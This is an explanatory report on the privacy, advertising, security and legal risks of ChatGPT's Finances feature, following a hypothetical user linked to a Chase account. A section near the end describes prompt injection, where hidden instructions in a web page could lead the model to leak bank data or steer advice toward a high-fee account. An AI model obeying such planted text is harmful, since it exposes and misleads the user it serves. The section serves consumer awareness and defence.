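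OpenAI opposed the order, arguing that it was far too broad and conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. It said it stored the preserved data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it to meet legal obligations.

The obligation to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. But in an October 22 update, Lightcap wrote that OpenAI was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because the Times continued to demand it. The set excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

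Someone in the United States who deleted a chat on June 1, 2025, would normally have expected it to be gone by July 1, but OpenAI may still have had it almost four months after that date. The stored data went back to April, probably because chats that users deleted in the month before the order were still within the 30-day limit when it took effect.

The order did not affect any data from Finances, which launched more than seven months after the obligation ended. A similar order today could cover Ruth's conversation about the dinner, even if she had deleted it a week earlier. It might also cover her synced transactions, depending on its wording.

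Ruth could not avoid such an order by changing a setting. The ChatGPT plans exempt in 2025 were for organizations, and Finances is available only on personal plans.

### Are users "always in control"?

OpenAI tells Finances users that they are "always in control" of their information, which is fair when it comes to stopping sharing. Ruth can disconnect at any time, through Plaid or Chase if ChatGPT is unavailable.

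She has less control over the copies that already exist. She can start the deletion of the synced data, but OpenAI decides when to finish it within the 30 days, and she has no obvious way to check that it has. The claim still holds reasonably well for this data, because one action covers all of it and the deadline is clear. It also holds for the financial memory, which she can read and delete herself, although OpenAI should say how long it keeps any logs.

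"Always" is too strong for the conversation. Ruth has to find the chat first, and after she deletes it, OpenAI can keep it for security reasons or a court can order the company to preserve it. She has even less control over Plaid's copy, because that control depends on which other apps she uses and on Plaid's exceptions. She can decide which apps may read Chase's record, but the dinner will stay on her bank statement.

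## What OpenAI may do with the data it holds

Until Ruth deletes her data, OpenAI can use some of it for more than answering her questions. Unless she changes a setting, OpenAI may train its models on her conversations about money, and contractors may read them. If she is on the Free or Go plan, those conversations may also affect which ads she sees. OpenAI has explained fairly clearly how it treats conversations, but has said much less about how it treats the bank data they draw on.

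### The training setting

Finances uses the same training setting as the rest of the user's ChatGPT account, "Improve the model for everyone," which is in Settings under Data controls. When it is on, OpenAI may train its models on what the user types, what ChatGPT replies and any files the user uploads.

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro. Go isn't in that list, but OpenAI treats it like the other personal plans in its rules for connected apps, so it probably has the same default.

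| Plan | Finances | Training by default | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | On | Yes, unless the user accepts lower limits |
| Go | Yes | Probably on | Yes |
| Plus and Pro | Yes | On | No |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu | No | Off | No |

Finances is available only on plans that have training on by default, so most people who link a bank account will have training on unless they have already opted out.

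Ruth can turn the setting off once for the web and her phone, and she keeps her chat history. But opting out does not cover everything:

- **Earlier conversations:** In OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the promise is that new conversations will not be used for training. If Ruth opts out on December 5, it does not cover her questions from November. Archiving those chats makes no difference.
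- **Ratings:** If she gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even though she has opted out.
- **Voice:** Voice mode has a separate control for sharing data for training.

The exception for ratings is easy to trigger in Finances, where users have good reason to flag a wrong total. Suppose ChatGPT counts Ruth's card payment twice and she selects thumbs down. OpenAI may then train on everything in that chat, including what she said earlier about her salary. If she types a correction instead, ChatGPT can fix the total and she stays opted out.

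In The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks*, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, advises users to disable training for sensitive chats. That is hard to do for one chat at a time because the setting covers the whole account. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, but ChatGPT cannot read linked accounts in them. The simplest way for Ruth to follow Kelley's advice is to opt out of training for all her chats before she links an account.

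### Does training cover the bank data itself?

OpenAI's statement about Finances covers "conversations," but it is unclear whether that includes the synced data. Suppose OpenAI holds 300 of Ruth's transactions. She asks about restaurants, and ChatGPT looks up 40 charges and names three of them in its answer. The statement could cover only those three charges, all 40, or all 300 transactions.

| Transactions | Can OpenAI train on them if the setting is on? |
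|---|---|
| The 3 in the answer | Yes, as part of the conversation |
| The 37 others that ChatGPT looked up | Probably |
| The 260 that ChatGPT did not look up | Unclear |

The middle row depends on OpenAI's rule for connected apps, which allows it to train on "information accessed from apps" if the setting is on. Users manage Finances alongside their apps, but OpenAI describes it as its own feature, separate from other companies' plugins, so OpenAI may not have written the rule with Finances in mind.

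OpenAI neither claims the right to train on the data in the last row nor rules it out. It describes training mainly in terms of content that people submit and the replies they get, which suggests that it doesn't train on the rest of the synced data. But OpenAI could settle the question with one sentence in its help page for Finances, which would help people who are deciding whether to link several years of brokerage records.

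OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. It does not explain how this works for bank transactions, which can identify a person without containing a name. The ChatGPT setting does not affect how Plaid trains its own model.

### What spending reveals about a person

Ridhi Shetty, a senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, criticized Finances when it launched. She told The Record that even without account numbers, the data can reveal "deeply personal details about a person's life, habits, vulnerabilities, and relationships."

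Ruth's checking account shows how a list of transactions can expose private details even if no single purchase is embarrassing. Her partner sends her $750 for rent every month, so if the payments stop, they may have separated. Regular payments to her sister suggest that someone else looks after her child. A charge from a therapist, a donation to a church or a run of overdraft fees would each reveal something she might not tell a colleague.

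Records of overdraft fees also have commercial value, because companies that sell short-term loans want to reach people who are running out of money. Shetty pointed out that OpenAI's announcement did not address whether the company could eventually use financial data for advertising or other commercial targeting, "despite the obvious incentives to do so." She also noted that a chatbot does not have a professional adviser's obligation to protect clients' privacy.

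In May, the question about ads was mostly about the future, because only Pro subscribers, who do not see ads, could use Finances. It became practical on October 2, when OpenAI opened Finances to Free and Go users.

### Ads on the Free and Go plans

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads are labeled, appear below ChatGPT's answers, and do not influence them. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

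To choose an ad, OpenAI considers the current conversation, the ad and what the advertiser is looking for. OpenAI tells advertisers in its guide that they can supply "context hints," which describe the conversations, topics or keywords that suit their product. A bank could presumably describe conversations about paying off credit cards. The hints guide the matching, but a conversation does not have to contain the exact words to match.

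How much else OpenAI uses depends on the user's settings.

| Setting | What can affect the ads |
|---|---|
| Personalized ads on, with "Past chats and memory" on | The current chat, past chats, memories, reactions to earlier ads, general location and language |
| Personalized ads on, with "Past chats and memory" off | The current chat, reactions to earlier ads, general location and language |
| Personalized ads off | The current chat, general location and language |
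| Ads-Free, on the Free plan | No ads |

When personalized ads are on, OpenAI counts "personalized model responses" as part of the current chat. These would include Finances answers based on a user's bank records. If Ruth asks how to pay off her credit card and ChatGPT replies with a plan based on her checking balance, OpenAI's policy appears to let the company use that reply to choose the ad below it.

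The policy also does not clearly keep ads out of conversations about money. OpenAI bars ads near sensitive topics, such as personal health, mental health and politics. Financial companies may advertise if they meet its eligibility criteria. When the ad test began, Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) quoted a broader exclusion for "sensitive or regulated topics," which might have covered personal finance. OpenAI's current answer about sensitive chats omits the word "regulated."

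It is also unclear whether OpenAI may use financial memories for ads. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called them "a dedicated type of memory used specifically to inform financial conversations." Taken literally, that rules out using them for ads. But the ad policy allows OpenAI to use memories and makes no exception for financial ones. As of late October, three weeks after Finances reached the plans with ads, the policy did not mention Finances or linked accounts.

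OpenAI is much clearer about what advertisers receive. It says it never sells them user data, and that they can see only totals such as views and clicks, not chats, memories or personal details. But if a lender aims an ad at conversations about debt and Ruth clicks through to its website, the lender can guess why she came, though ads are matched to conversations too loosely for it to be sure.

OpenAI has therefore answered only part of Shetty's question. It has ruled out giving users' conversations to advertisers, but it has not ruled out using a conversation about someone's bank account to choose an ad.

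Ruth can limit this by turning off personalized ads, which stops OpenAI from using her other chats to choose ads, though it still uses the current one. To avoid ads on the Free plan, she has to accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Axios reported in February that Go users had the same option, but OpenAI now offers it only on Free. A Go subscriber who wants no ads has to move to Free and accept those limits, or pay for Plus or Pro.

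If she keeps the ads, she can open "About this ad" to see why a particular ad appeared. Ads controls also lists the topics OpenAI uses to make her ads more relevant. If "credit card debt" appeared there after a conversation in Finances, she would learn more from that than from the policy. If she deletes her ads data, OpenAI stops using it for ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days.

Shetty could also have had in mind commercial targeting other than ads, such as the credit card recommendations that OpenAI planned with Intuit. These would appear in the answer itself, where people expect impartial advice. The launch announcement does not say whether either company would earn a fee for each application. If either did, users would need to know before taking the advice.

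### When people read the conversations

OpenAI also uses people to improve its models. Citing leaked internal documents and prompts, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. One aim was to make ChatGPT less inclined to flatter users and agree with them.

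The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first, but that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, wrote that reviewers can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. Constantin added that, according to OpenAI, the model it uses to remove personal information can miss uncommon identifiers.

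Financial conversations are hard to anonymize. Suppose a reviewer gets the chat about Ruth's birthday dinner. The filter might remove her name and her sister's but leave the restaurant, the date, the $64 and the $1,500 rent she splits with her partner. A stranger probably could not identify her from those details, but a friend who had been at the dinner could, and would also learn what she pays in rent.

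It is unclear whether contractors have reviewed any conversations from Finances. OpenAI has not announced an exemption for them, and Finances follows the setting that controls this kind of review. In its help page on consumer data, OpenAI gives four reasons why authorized staff and outside service providers may read a user's content:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident
- to provide support or fix a problem with the product
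- to handle legal matters
- to improve its models, unless the user has opted out

Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" should therefore keep Ruth's new conversations out of the contractors' queue, but someone at OpenAI could still read them for the first three reasons. OpenAI says it logs all such access and limits it to people who need it.

The same help page has a warning: "Please do not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used." This is reasonable advice for a general chatbot, but it is difficult to follow in Finances, which needs sensitive information to work. ChatGPT brings that information into the conversation without Ruth having to enter it.

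### The September class action

On September 16, two days after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent.

Law360 calls the case a proposed class action, meaning that the two users want to represent others as well but need a judge to approve the class first. It is unclear how OpenAI has answered the complaint or whether the court has ruled on anything. As Law360 summarizes it, the allegation concerns ChatGPT conversations in general and does not mention Finances.

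Much may depend on what counts as consent. OpenAI can point out that its help pages now tell users about human access and that users can opt out. The plaintiffs can reply that the setting is on by default, so a person who never opens it hasn't specifically agreed to anything. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users don't know people read their chats. When Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users this, the company did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page, as Constantin reported.

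Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Over a third had still discussed their personal finances with a chatbot. The survey suggests that many people would want to know about human review before they link a bank account, though it cannot show that OpenAI misled anyone.

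### The suit over Meta and Google

In a separate lawsuit, a ChatGPT user claims that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The case is before Judge Marilyn Huff in the federal court for the Southern District of California.

On August 19, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the user had accepted its terms of use and privacy policy, which tell people that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties." The argument is that she consented to any such disclosure, and it is not an admission that OpenAI sent her queries to either company. It is unclear whether the judge has ruled.

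ClawBeat's *Humans Are Reading Your ChatGPT Chats, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), an automated news summary, describes what may be the same complaint, though its headline seems to belong to the September case. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI put Meta's and Google's tracking technology on the ChatGPT website, and that this exposed her queries about her health, diet and business projects while she was logged in to those companies' services. She relies on federal and California privacy laws.

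The dispute probably predates Finances, since Tom's Guide's *What sane individual feels comfortable giving this level of access to OpenAI* was already reporting a class action over ChatGPT data that OpenAI had allegedly shared with Google and Meta when Finances launched in May. If the tracking worked as alleged, Ruth's greater risk would be in what she types. Her transactions travel from Plaid's servers to OpenAI's, so a tracker in her browser would not capture that transfer. But it might capture a question such as "How do I pay off the $900 on my Chase card?"

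OpenAI also argues in court that users agreed to have their prompts disclosed to third parties, which makes its public promise not to share conversations with advertisers look narrower. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI uses many outside companies for services other than advertising. But someone who reads only the promise about advertisers would not learn how much the privacy policy allows. Federal law may set stricter limits on what a company can do with data from a linked bank account.

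### How Claude compares

*Now Claude can help with your finances too* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 5 that Anthropic offers a similar feature in Claude. Anthropic also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, Anthropic told 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that this applies to users who switch the setting on and that it removes account identifiers before the review.

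| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Whose chats people may review to improve the models | Users who have not opted out | Users who have switched the setting on |
| What the company says it removes first | Personal information, though some can get through | Account identifiers |

On that description, Claude's approach better protects people who never look at their settings. If Ruth had signed up for both chatbots and left her settings alone, contractors could review her ChatGPT conversations but not her Claude ones. In practice, the difference depends on how Anthropic presents the choice, because many people will accept whatever a sign-up screen suggests.

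Anthropic made that statement about chats in general in September, before it released its finance feature, so the statement does not establish how the company treats linked bank data. Before linking an account to Claude, Ruth should check whether the setting covers synced transactions as well as conversations. She should also check whether rating an answer overrides her choice, as it does in ChatGPT.

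## Security risks that remain when ChatGPT cannot move money

Someone who breaks into Ruth's ChatGPT account cannot use Finances to take the $2,000 in her checking account. But they can read almost everything she can, and what they learn may help them steal from her in another way. Her data could also leave ChatGPT without a break-in, through another app, a web search, or a web page with hidden instructions for the model.

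### What an intruder would see

An intruder could open the Finances page and see Ruth's balance, her spending by category and her upcoming bills. They could also read her financial memories and her old conversations, including those unrelated to money. They would not get her Chase password or the access token that OpenAI uses to fetch her data. They also would not see her full account number unless she had uploaded a document that shows it.

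If Ruth has connected Experian, the intruder could also see her credit report. She kept her Chase credit card out of Finances, but the report would probably list it, along with its balance, limit and payment history.

Tax documents are a further risk. OpenAI adds an extra layer of encryption to files that users upload during a Tax Checkup and tries to remove Social Security numbers before the model processes the files. These protections don't cover files from other conversations, so an intruder might find a user's Social Security number in a tax form uploaded to an ordinary chat.

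These details could make a scam more convincing. Suppose a caller says he works in Chase's fraud department and mentions the $64 birthday dinner and Ruth's $1,500 rent. She might believe him and read out the security code that Chase has just texted her. ChatGPT's read-only access would not prevent the theft, because it would happen at Chase. Criminals already seek out ChatGPT conversations for this purpose, according to *Потурбуйтеся про захист акаунта в ChatGPT, оскільки наслідки його викрадення будуть страшними*, a Ukrainian news report by 24 Канал.

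The Experian connection could also help Ruth catch some fraud by alerting her to a new account, credit inquiry or address on her report. But an intruder in her ChatGPT account could turn those alerts off. ChatGPT cannot freeze her credit, so she would have to contact Experian to do that.

Diana Kelley of Noma Security told The Record that view-only access is "meaningfully safer" than letting an AI agent move money, but that it "does not mean low-risk." She said an intruder may get a combined picture of someone's balances, debts, goals and financial history. Ram Varadarajan, the chief executive of Acalvio, warned that keeping all this in one place makes the account a more valuable target. The security company ESET adds that the harm from a stolen account depends on which services the user has connected, and that a trading plugin, for example, would add to the risk (Useche, 2026, *What Happens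 If Your ChatGPT Account Gets Stolen?*).

All three companies sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. But anyone who has linked an account can check their main point by opening the Finances page and seeing how much a stranger could learn from it.

### What multi-factor authentication stops

A wave of attacks in early 2026 used stolen passwords to take over accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026). Multi-factor authentication (MFA) makes such takeovers harder by asking for a second proof of identity at sign-in. If Ruth used the same password for ChatGPT and a shopping site, and thieves stole it from the shopping site, MFA would normally keep them out of ChatGPT. OpenAI suggested MFA in its launch announcement for Finances but did not present it as a requirement.

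OpenAI lets users choose among codes from an authenticator app, codes sent by text or WhatsApp, approval prompts on a trusted device, and passkeys. A fake sign-in page can collect a code, and someone who takes over Ruth's phone number can receive her texts. A passkey is a digital key stored on a phone, computer or physical security key, and a fake page cannot collect it because it works only on the real site.

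Adding a passkey does not help much if weaker sign-in methods still work. According to OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)*, ChatGPT offers the most secure method first, but the person signing in can pick any other enabled method. If an account has both a passkey and text codes, an intruder who has the password can choose the text code.

Turning on MFA also doesn't sign out an intruder who is already in the account. To do that, Ruth would have to select "Log out of all devices," which can take up to 30 minutes. Before that, she can check the list of active sessions for an unfamiliar device or location.

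On April 30, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced an optional setting that turns off passwords. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) calls this important because many services add passkeys but still accept a password.

| Threat | Ordinary MFA | Advanced Account Security |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen password | Usually stops it | Stops it, because passwords no longer work |
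| A fake sign-in page | May fail if the user enters a code | Designed to stop it |
| A hijacked phone number | May fail if text codes are on | Stops sign-in and recovery by text |
| An intruder who is already signed in | Leaves them signed in | Signs out all devices at setup, then shortens sessions |
| A breach at OpenAI or Plaid | No protection | No protection |
| Hidden instructions in a web page | No protection | No protection |

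The setting also emails users about logins and keeps their conversations out of model training. Its main drawback is that users risk losing access to their accounts. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* tells users to set up at least two sign-in methods and save a set of recovery keys. If Ruth lost her sign-in methods, she would have to enter a recovery key and then wait 48 hours to get back in. If she lost the keys too, she might never regain access, and OpenAI's support staff could not reset her password.

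OpenAI designed the setting mainly for people at higher risk, such as journalists and officials. It also makes sense for someone who has linked several financial accounts and can keep the recovery keys safe. Ordinary MFA is the minimum for anyone else who uses Finances, preferably with an authenticator app or passkey and text codes turned off.

No sign-in method protects against every flaw in ChatGPT itself. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the security firm Parameter Labs described a flaw that could expose a signed-in user's private data, and that OpenAI has since fixed it. It is unclear whether data from Finances was at risk.

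### What other apps and search providers could receive

Ruth's financial details could also reach another company during normal use. Like the Coinbase plugin, other apps she enables may draw on her conversations and memories, and OpenAI says ChatGPT can use information from apps when it searches the web. These are general rules, and OpenAI does not say whether they apply to Finances.

The rule about conversations probably does apply to chats about linked accounts, since OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* makes no exception for them. Suppose ChatGPT tells Ruth that she has $300 left in her budget this month, and she then asks a travel app in the same chat to find a weekend trip. The app could receive the $300 figure and would handle it under its own privacy policy, so disconnecting Chase from ChatGPT would not delete the app's copy.

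It is less clear whether other companies can receive financial memories. OpenAI says these memories are for financial conversations, which suggests that the travel app should not get them. But a conversation with a tax or trading plugin is also financial, so OpenAI's statement does not clearly rule out sharing them with those companies.

| Information | Could another app receive it? | Could it affect a web search? |
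|---|---|---|
| Finances answers in the current chat | Probably, if relevant | Probably, unless OpenAI blocks this for Finances |
| Ordinary memories | Yes, when permitted | Yes |
| Financial memories | Unclear | Unclear |
| Synced data that ChatGPT has not used in the chat | OpenAI describes no such sharing | OpenAI describes no such use |

OpenAI says some connected sources restrict web searches, but it does not say whether Finances is one of them. An image in its launch announcement shows ChatGPT making a five-year home-buying plan from a user's finances and data on the Chicago housing market. This suggests ChatGPT can combine data from linked accounts with outside information, but the image does not show what ChatGPT sent out to get that information.

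Searches usually reveal less than apps do. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT rewrites the user's question as one or more short queries and may send them to outside search providers, without the user's IP address or account information. If Ruth asks where her $2,000 would earn more interest, ChatGPT might search for "best savings account rates," which reveals nothing about her. Even a query that mentioned $2,000 and overdraft fees would be hard to trace to her without her name or another identifying detail.

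One way to prevent such leaks is to keep the data away from the model. Experian does this in a separate ChatGPT app for its UK customers, according to the payments news site The Paypers. The app shows the credit score in a secure widget, and Experian says the AI model neither receives the score nor uses it in its answers. This is safer but less useful, because ChatGPT cannot explain how the score affects a particular plan. In the United States, Finances lets users ask ChatGPT about their credit reports, so the model needs access to the data.

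### Instructions hidden in outside text

A language model can mistake text it reads for an instruction from the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file. If ChatGPT follows them, it could act incorrectly or expose sensitive data, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* explains.

Read-only access does not prevent this kind of leak. It limits what ChatGPT can do at Chase, but an attacker who wants Ruth's data only needs ChatGPT to read it and send it somewhere else.

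Hidden instructions could also cost Ruth money even if none of her data leaks. If she asks ChatGPT to compare savings accounts, one of the pages it reads could contain hidden instructions to recommend an account with high fees. If ChatGPT follows them, Ruth might move her money there herself. She may trust the advice more because it is based on her own balance and goals, which would make the trick harder to notice.

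OpenAI calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem." Its safeguards include isolating code from the rest of the system, blocking some ways of sending data out through web addresses, and monitoring for attacks. OpenAI has not published results showing how well these safeguards protect Finances.

OpenAI's strictest safeguard is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that the company first offered to organizations and extended to many personal accounts in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off features such as deep research and agent mode. This gives an attacker fewer ways to get data out. But ChatGPT can still read hidden instructions, which can make its answers wrong.

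Finances does not work in Lockdown Mode, a setting OpenAI designed for people who handle sensitive data. Ruth would have to turn it off to ask ChatGPT about her bank account.

She can turn it off for a single chat, which should make Finances available there while her other chats stay protected. That chat would have only the ordinary safeguards, so it would be sensible not to ask ChatGPT to read unfamiliar websites, files or emails there. If she needs to compare savings accounts online, she can use a separate chat and not mention her balance.

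According to The Decoder, an earlier version of OpenAI's advice said that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk," though its impact could grow. The current version drops that statement and calls prompt injection "a known security risk."

### How a budgeting app compares

People who use budgeting apps already face many of these risks. The Next Web notes that Finances gets its data through the same Plaid system as most major budgeting apps. Dylan Lerner, an analyst at Javelin Strategy, told American Banker that AI models need verified financial data and that "Plaid is a safe shortcut."

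Plaid is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 27701, which covers privacy. It also complies with SOC 2, under which an independent auditor examines a company's controls. This outside evidence makes it more likely that Plaid manages security carefully, but it does not rule out a breach. It also does not cover what OpenAI does with the data after Plaid delivers it.

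| Risk | Typical budgeting app without a chatbot | Finances in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| A breach at Plaid | Could expose linked data | Could expose linked data |
| A stolen app account | Reveals balances, spending and budgets | Reveals those, plus conversations and memories |
| Leaks to other services | Depends on the app's connections | Possible through enabled apps and web searches |
| Hidden instructions | Little risk, because no model reads outside text | Could expose data or distort advice |

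Most of the risk ChatGPT adds comes from combining financial data with other information. A budgeting app may show that Ruth's partner sends her $750 a month. She may also have told ChatGPT that the couple are thinking of separating and that she is worried about the rent. An intruder could ask ChatGPT for a summary connecting these facts instead of searching through months of records.

A budgeting app that can pay bills or transfer money may give a thief a more direct way to steal than Finances does. Hidden instructions may also be a risk in budgeting apps that have their own AI assistants.

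If Ruth only wants a monthly spending total, a simple read-only budgeting app gives her that with fewer ways for her data to leak. The extra risk of Finances is easier to justify if she wants to discuss her spending and plans. She can reduce that risk by linking only the accounts she needs, disconnecting apps she no longer uses, and deleting old chats and memories, as Kelley recommends.

### Has there been a breach?

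As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a confirmed breach of Finances or its Plaid connection. The OECD's AI incident monitor classifies the launch as a possible source of future harm, with no direct harm reported. Its entry, *ChatGPT Launches Financial Management Feature, Raising Privacy Concerns*, is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views.

The lack of reports is encouraging, but Finances is less than seven months old, and Free and Go users have had it for only about two months. A large breach might take longer than that to become public. The takeover of a single account might never be reported, and a victim who lost money to a scam caller might not know that the caller's information came from ChatGPT.

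Tom's Guide noted in May that OpenAI's announcement did not say what protection users would have after a data breach.

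## Which laws govern the flow of data from bank to ChatGPT

No single U.S. law covers the whole route of Ruth's transactions from Chase to ChatGPT. A 2024 federal rule would have set terms for both stages, but a court put it on hold in October 2025. Until a new rule replaces it, an older financial privacy law, general consumer protection law and contracts between the companies govern the flow.

| | Chase to Plaid | Plaid to OpenAI |
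|---|---|---|
| 2024 rule under Section 1033 (on hold) | Would make Chase share the data for free | Would limit what OpenAI may do with the data |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Covers Chase and almost certainly Plaid | Probably limits reuse of the data, but may not fully cover OpenAI |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Covers Plaid but not banks | Covers both companies |
| Contracts | Between JPMorgan Chase and Plaid | Between Plaid and OpenAI |

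### The bank's duty to share

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, requires a bank to give consumers, on request, the information it holds about the financial products they got from it. In October 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a detailed rule implementing this requirement.

Under the rule, a bank must share a customer's data with the customer and with any company the customer authorizes, including aggregators such as Plaid. The Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which put the rule on hold, lists what the bank must supply: balances, past transactions, upcoming bills, and payment details such as account and routing numbers. The bank must build a connection for sharing this data and cannot charge for access. It can refuse a request on security grounds only in narrow circumstances.

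The rule covers fewer types of accounts than Finances does. It applies to consumer credit cards and to accounts, mainly checking and savings, that fall under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments. Ruth's checking account and credit card would qualify, but a mortgage or car loan would not, and many investment accounts probably wouldn't either. Even if the rule took effect, ChatGPT would still depend on voluntary agreements for much of the loan and investment data it uses.

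### What the rule would require of OpenAI

The rule also limits the company that receives the data to collecting, using and keeping what it reasonably needs to provide the product the customer asked for. The CFPB specifically ruled out targeted advertising, as American Banker's *What's next in the fight over the CFPB's open banking rule?* notes.

Consent would last at most a year. Plaid explains that if Ruth did not renew it, OpenAI could no longer use or keep the data it had collected, unless it still reasonably needed the data to provide what she had requested. OpenAI would have to make revoking consent as easy as giving it, and would have to tell Plaid and Chase if she revoked hers.

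| Under the 2024 rule | What Ruth has now |
|---|---|
| OpenAI may use her bank data only as needed for Finances | OpenAI's own policies, which leave some uses unclear |
| No targeted advertising with the data | An ad policy that makes no exception for Finances |
| New consent every year | Chase's own time limit, if she did not get the "always" option |
| OpenAI stops using and keeping the data when consent ends, with exceptions | A promise to delete synced data within 30 days if she disconnects in ChatGPT |

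The rule in the last row would help people who forget about a linked account, because OpenAI would need a reason to keep their old transactions after their consent expired.

It is harder to judge whether the rule allows model training. The rule lets a company use the data where reasonably necessary to improve the product the customer requested. OpenAI could argue that training on Ruth's transactions makes Finances better at sorting purchases. It would be harder to argue that using them to train a general model, which also writes code and poetry, was necessary for Finances.

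### Why the rule is on hold

A Kentucky bank and two banking groups sued the CFPB on the day it finalized the rule. Under new leadership in 2025, the agency told the court that its own rule was unlawful, and in July it decided to write a new one. The Financial Technology Association (2025), a trade group that includes Plaid, had asked to join the case because it no longer trusted the CFPB to defend the rule.

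The main legal dispute is whether an app can be a consumer's "representative." Under Dodd-Frank, the term "consumer" also covers a person's agent, trustee or representative. The trade group argued that an app becomes a representative when a customer authorizes it to get data. The banks replied that agents and trustees owe a duty of loyalty, so a representative must owe a similar duty, and that a company selling an app does not.

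The court found the banks' reading more likely to be right. It also found that the CFPB had probably failed to consider how several provisions together would affect data security, including ones that require banks to share payment details and give them few grounds for refusing access. On October 29, 2025, the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finishes reconsidering it.

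If that reading of "representative" survives, Ruth could still ask Chase for her own data, but Section 1033 would not require Chase to give it to a company that, like OpenAI, says it is not her fiduciary.

### The position in December 2026

The rule has not been repealed, but the CFPB still cannot enforce it. The CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* page says that the court has stayed the compliance dates. The first date would have been June 30, 2026, for the largest institutions.

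On March 30, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit also agreed to pause an appeal over the rule while the CFPB writes a replacement, according to Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB's open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026). The banks had argued that a decision on the old rule would probably make no practical difference.

The replacement has moved slowly. The CFPB first planned an interim rule that could take effect before the public commented on it. By January 2026 the agency had gone back to the full rulemaking process, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). In August, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reported that the CFPB had sent its proposal to the White House office that reviews major regulations.

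That review normally takes up to 90 days, which would have ended around early November, but the office can extend it. The August submission appears to be the latest formal step. After the review, the CFPB still has to publish the proposal, collect comments and issue a final rule, so banks and apps are unlikely to face new federal duties before 2027. More lawsuits could delay them further. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the proposal's terms on fees.

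States might try to enforce the existing rule sooner. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that the court's order binds only the CFPB, so state officials could argue that they are free to act. A bank would have a good reply, because the court also wrote that it was postponing the rule's effective date, and the CFPB treats the deadlines as suspended for everyone.

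New York lawmakers have proposed a state version. Their bills would cover all consumer financial products, including the loans and investments that the federal rule leaves out. The bills would also ban fees for data and set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both were still in committee in June.

American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) reports that large banks are still building connections with outside companies because customers want them and they are safer than sharing passwords. Ruth can link Chase to ChatGPT because Chase and Plaid have agreed on terms, which can include a price while the rule is on hold.

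### Should banks charge for the data?

JPMorgan Chase, the parent company of Ruth's bank, announced in 2025 that it would charge for access to its customers' data. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* suggests that the CFPB decided to rewrite the federal rule, instead of asking the court to strike it down, partly because aggregators and their allies lobbied against such fees.

Banks say that running secure connections costs money and that the companies using them should help pay. The CFPB estimated that banks would spend up to $47 million a year complying with the 2024 rule, which smaller banks may find harder to afford. PYMNTS's *14,000 Open Banking Rule Comments Show Deep Divides Over Privacy* reports that Axos Bank told the CFPB a complete ban on fees could impose undue costs. PYMNTS's *Data Privacy and Access Emerge as Flashpoints in Open Banking Debate* quotes another argument from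 supporters of fees, that aggregators and apps earn money from products built on bank data.

The other side argues that Congress gave consumers a right to their data, and that a bank could use fees to weaken that right. A bank that offers its own budgeting tools or investment accounts has a reason to make competing apps more expensive. The CFPB made this point when it banned fees in 2024, and added that nobody had proposed a workable test for a "reasonable" fee. FDATA, a trade group for companies that share financial data, has urged the agency to keep the ban. Plaid, which would otherwise have to pay the fees, supported free access when the CFPB first proposed the rule.

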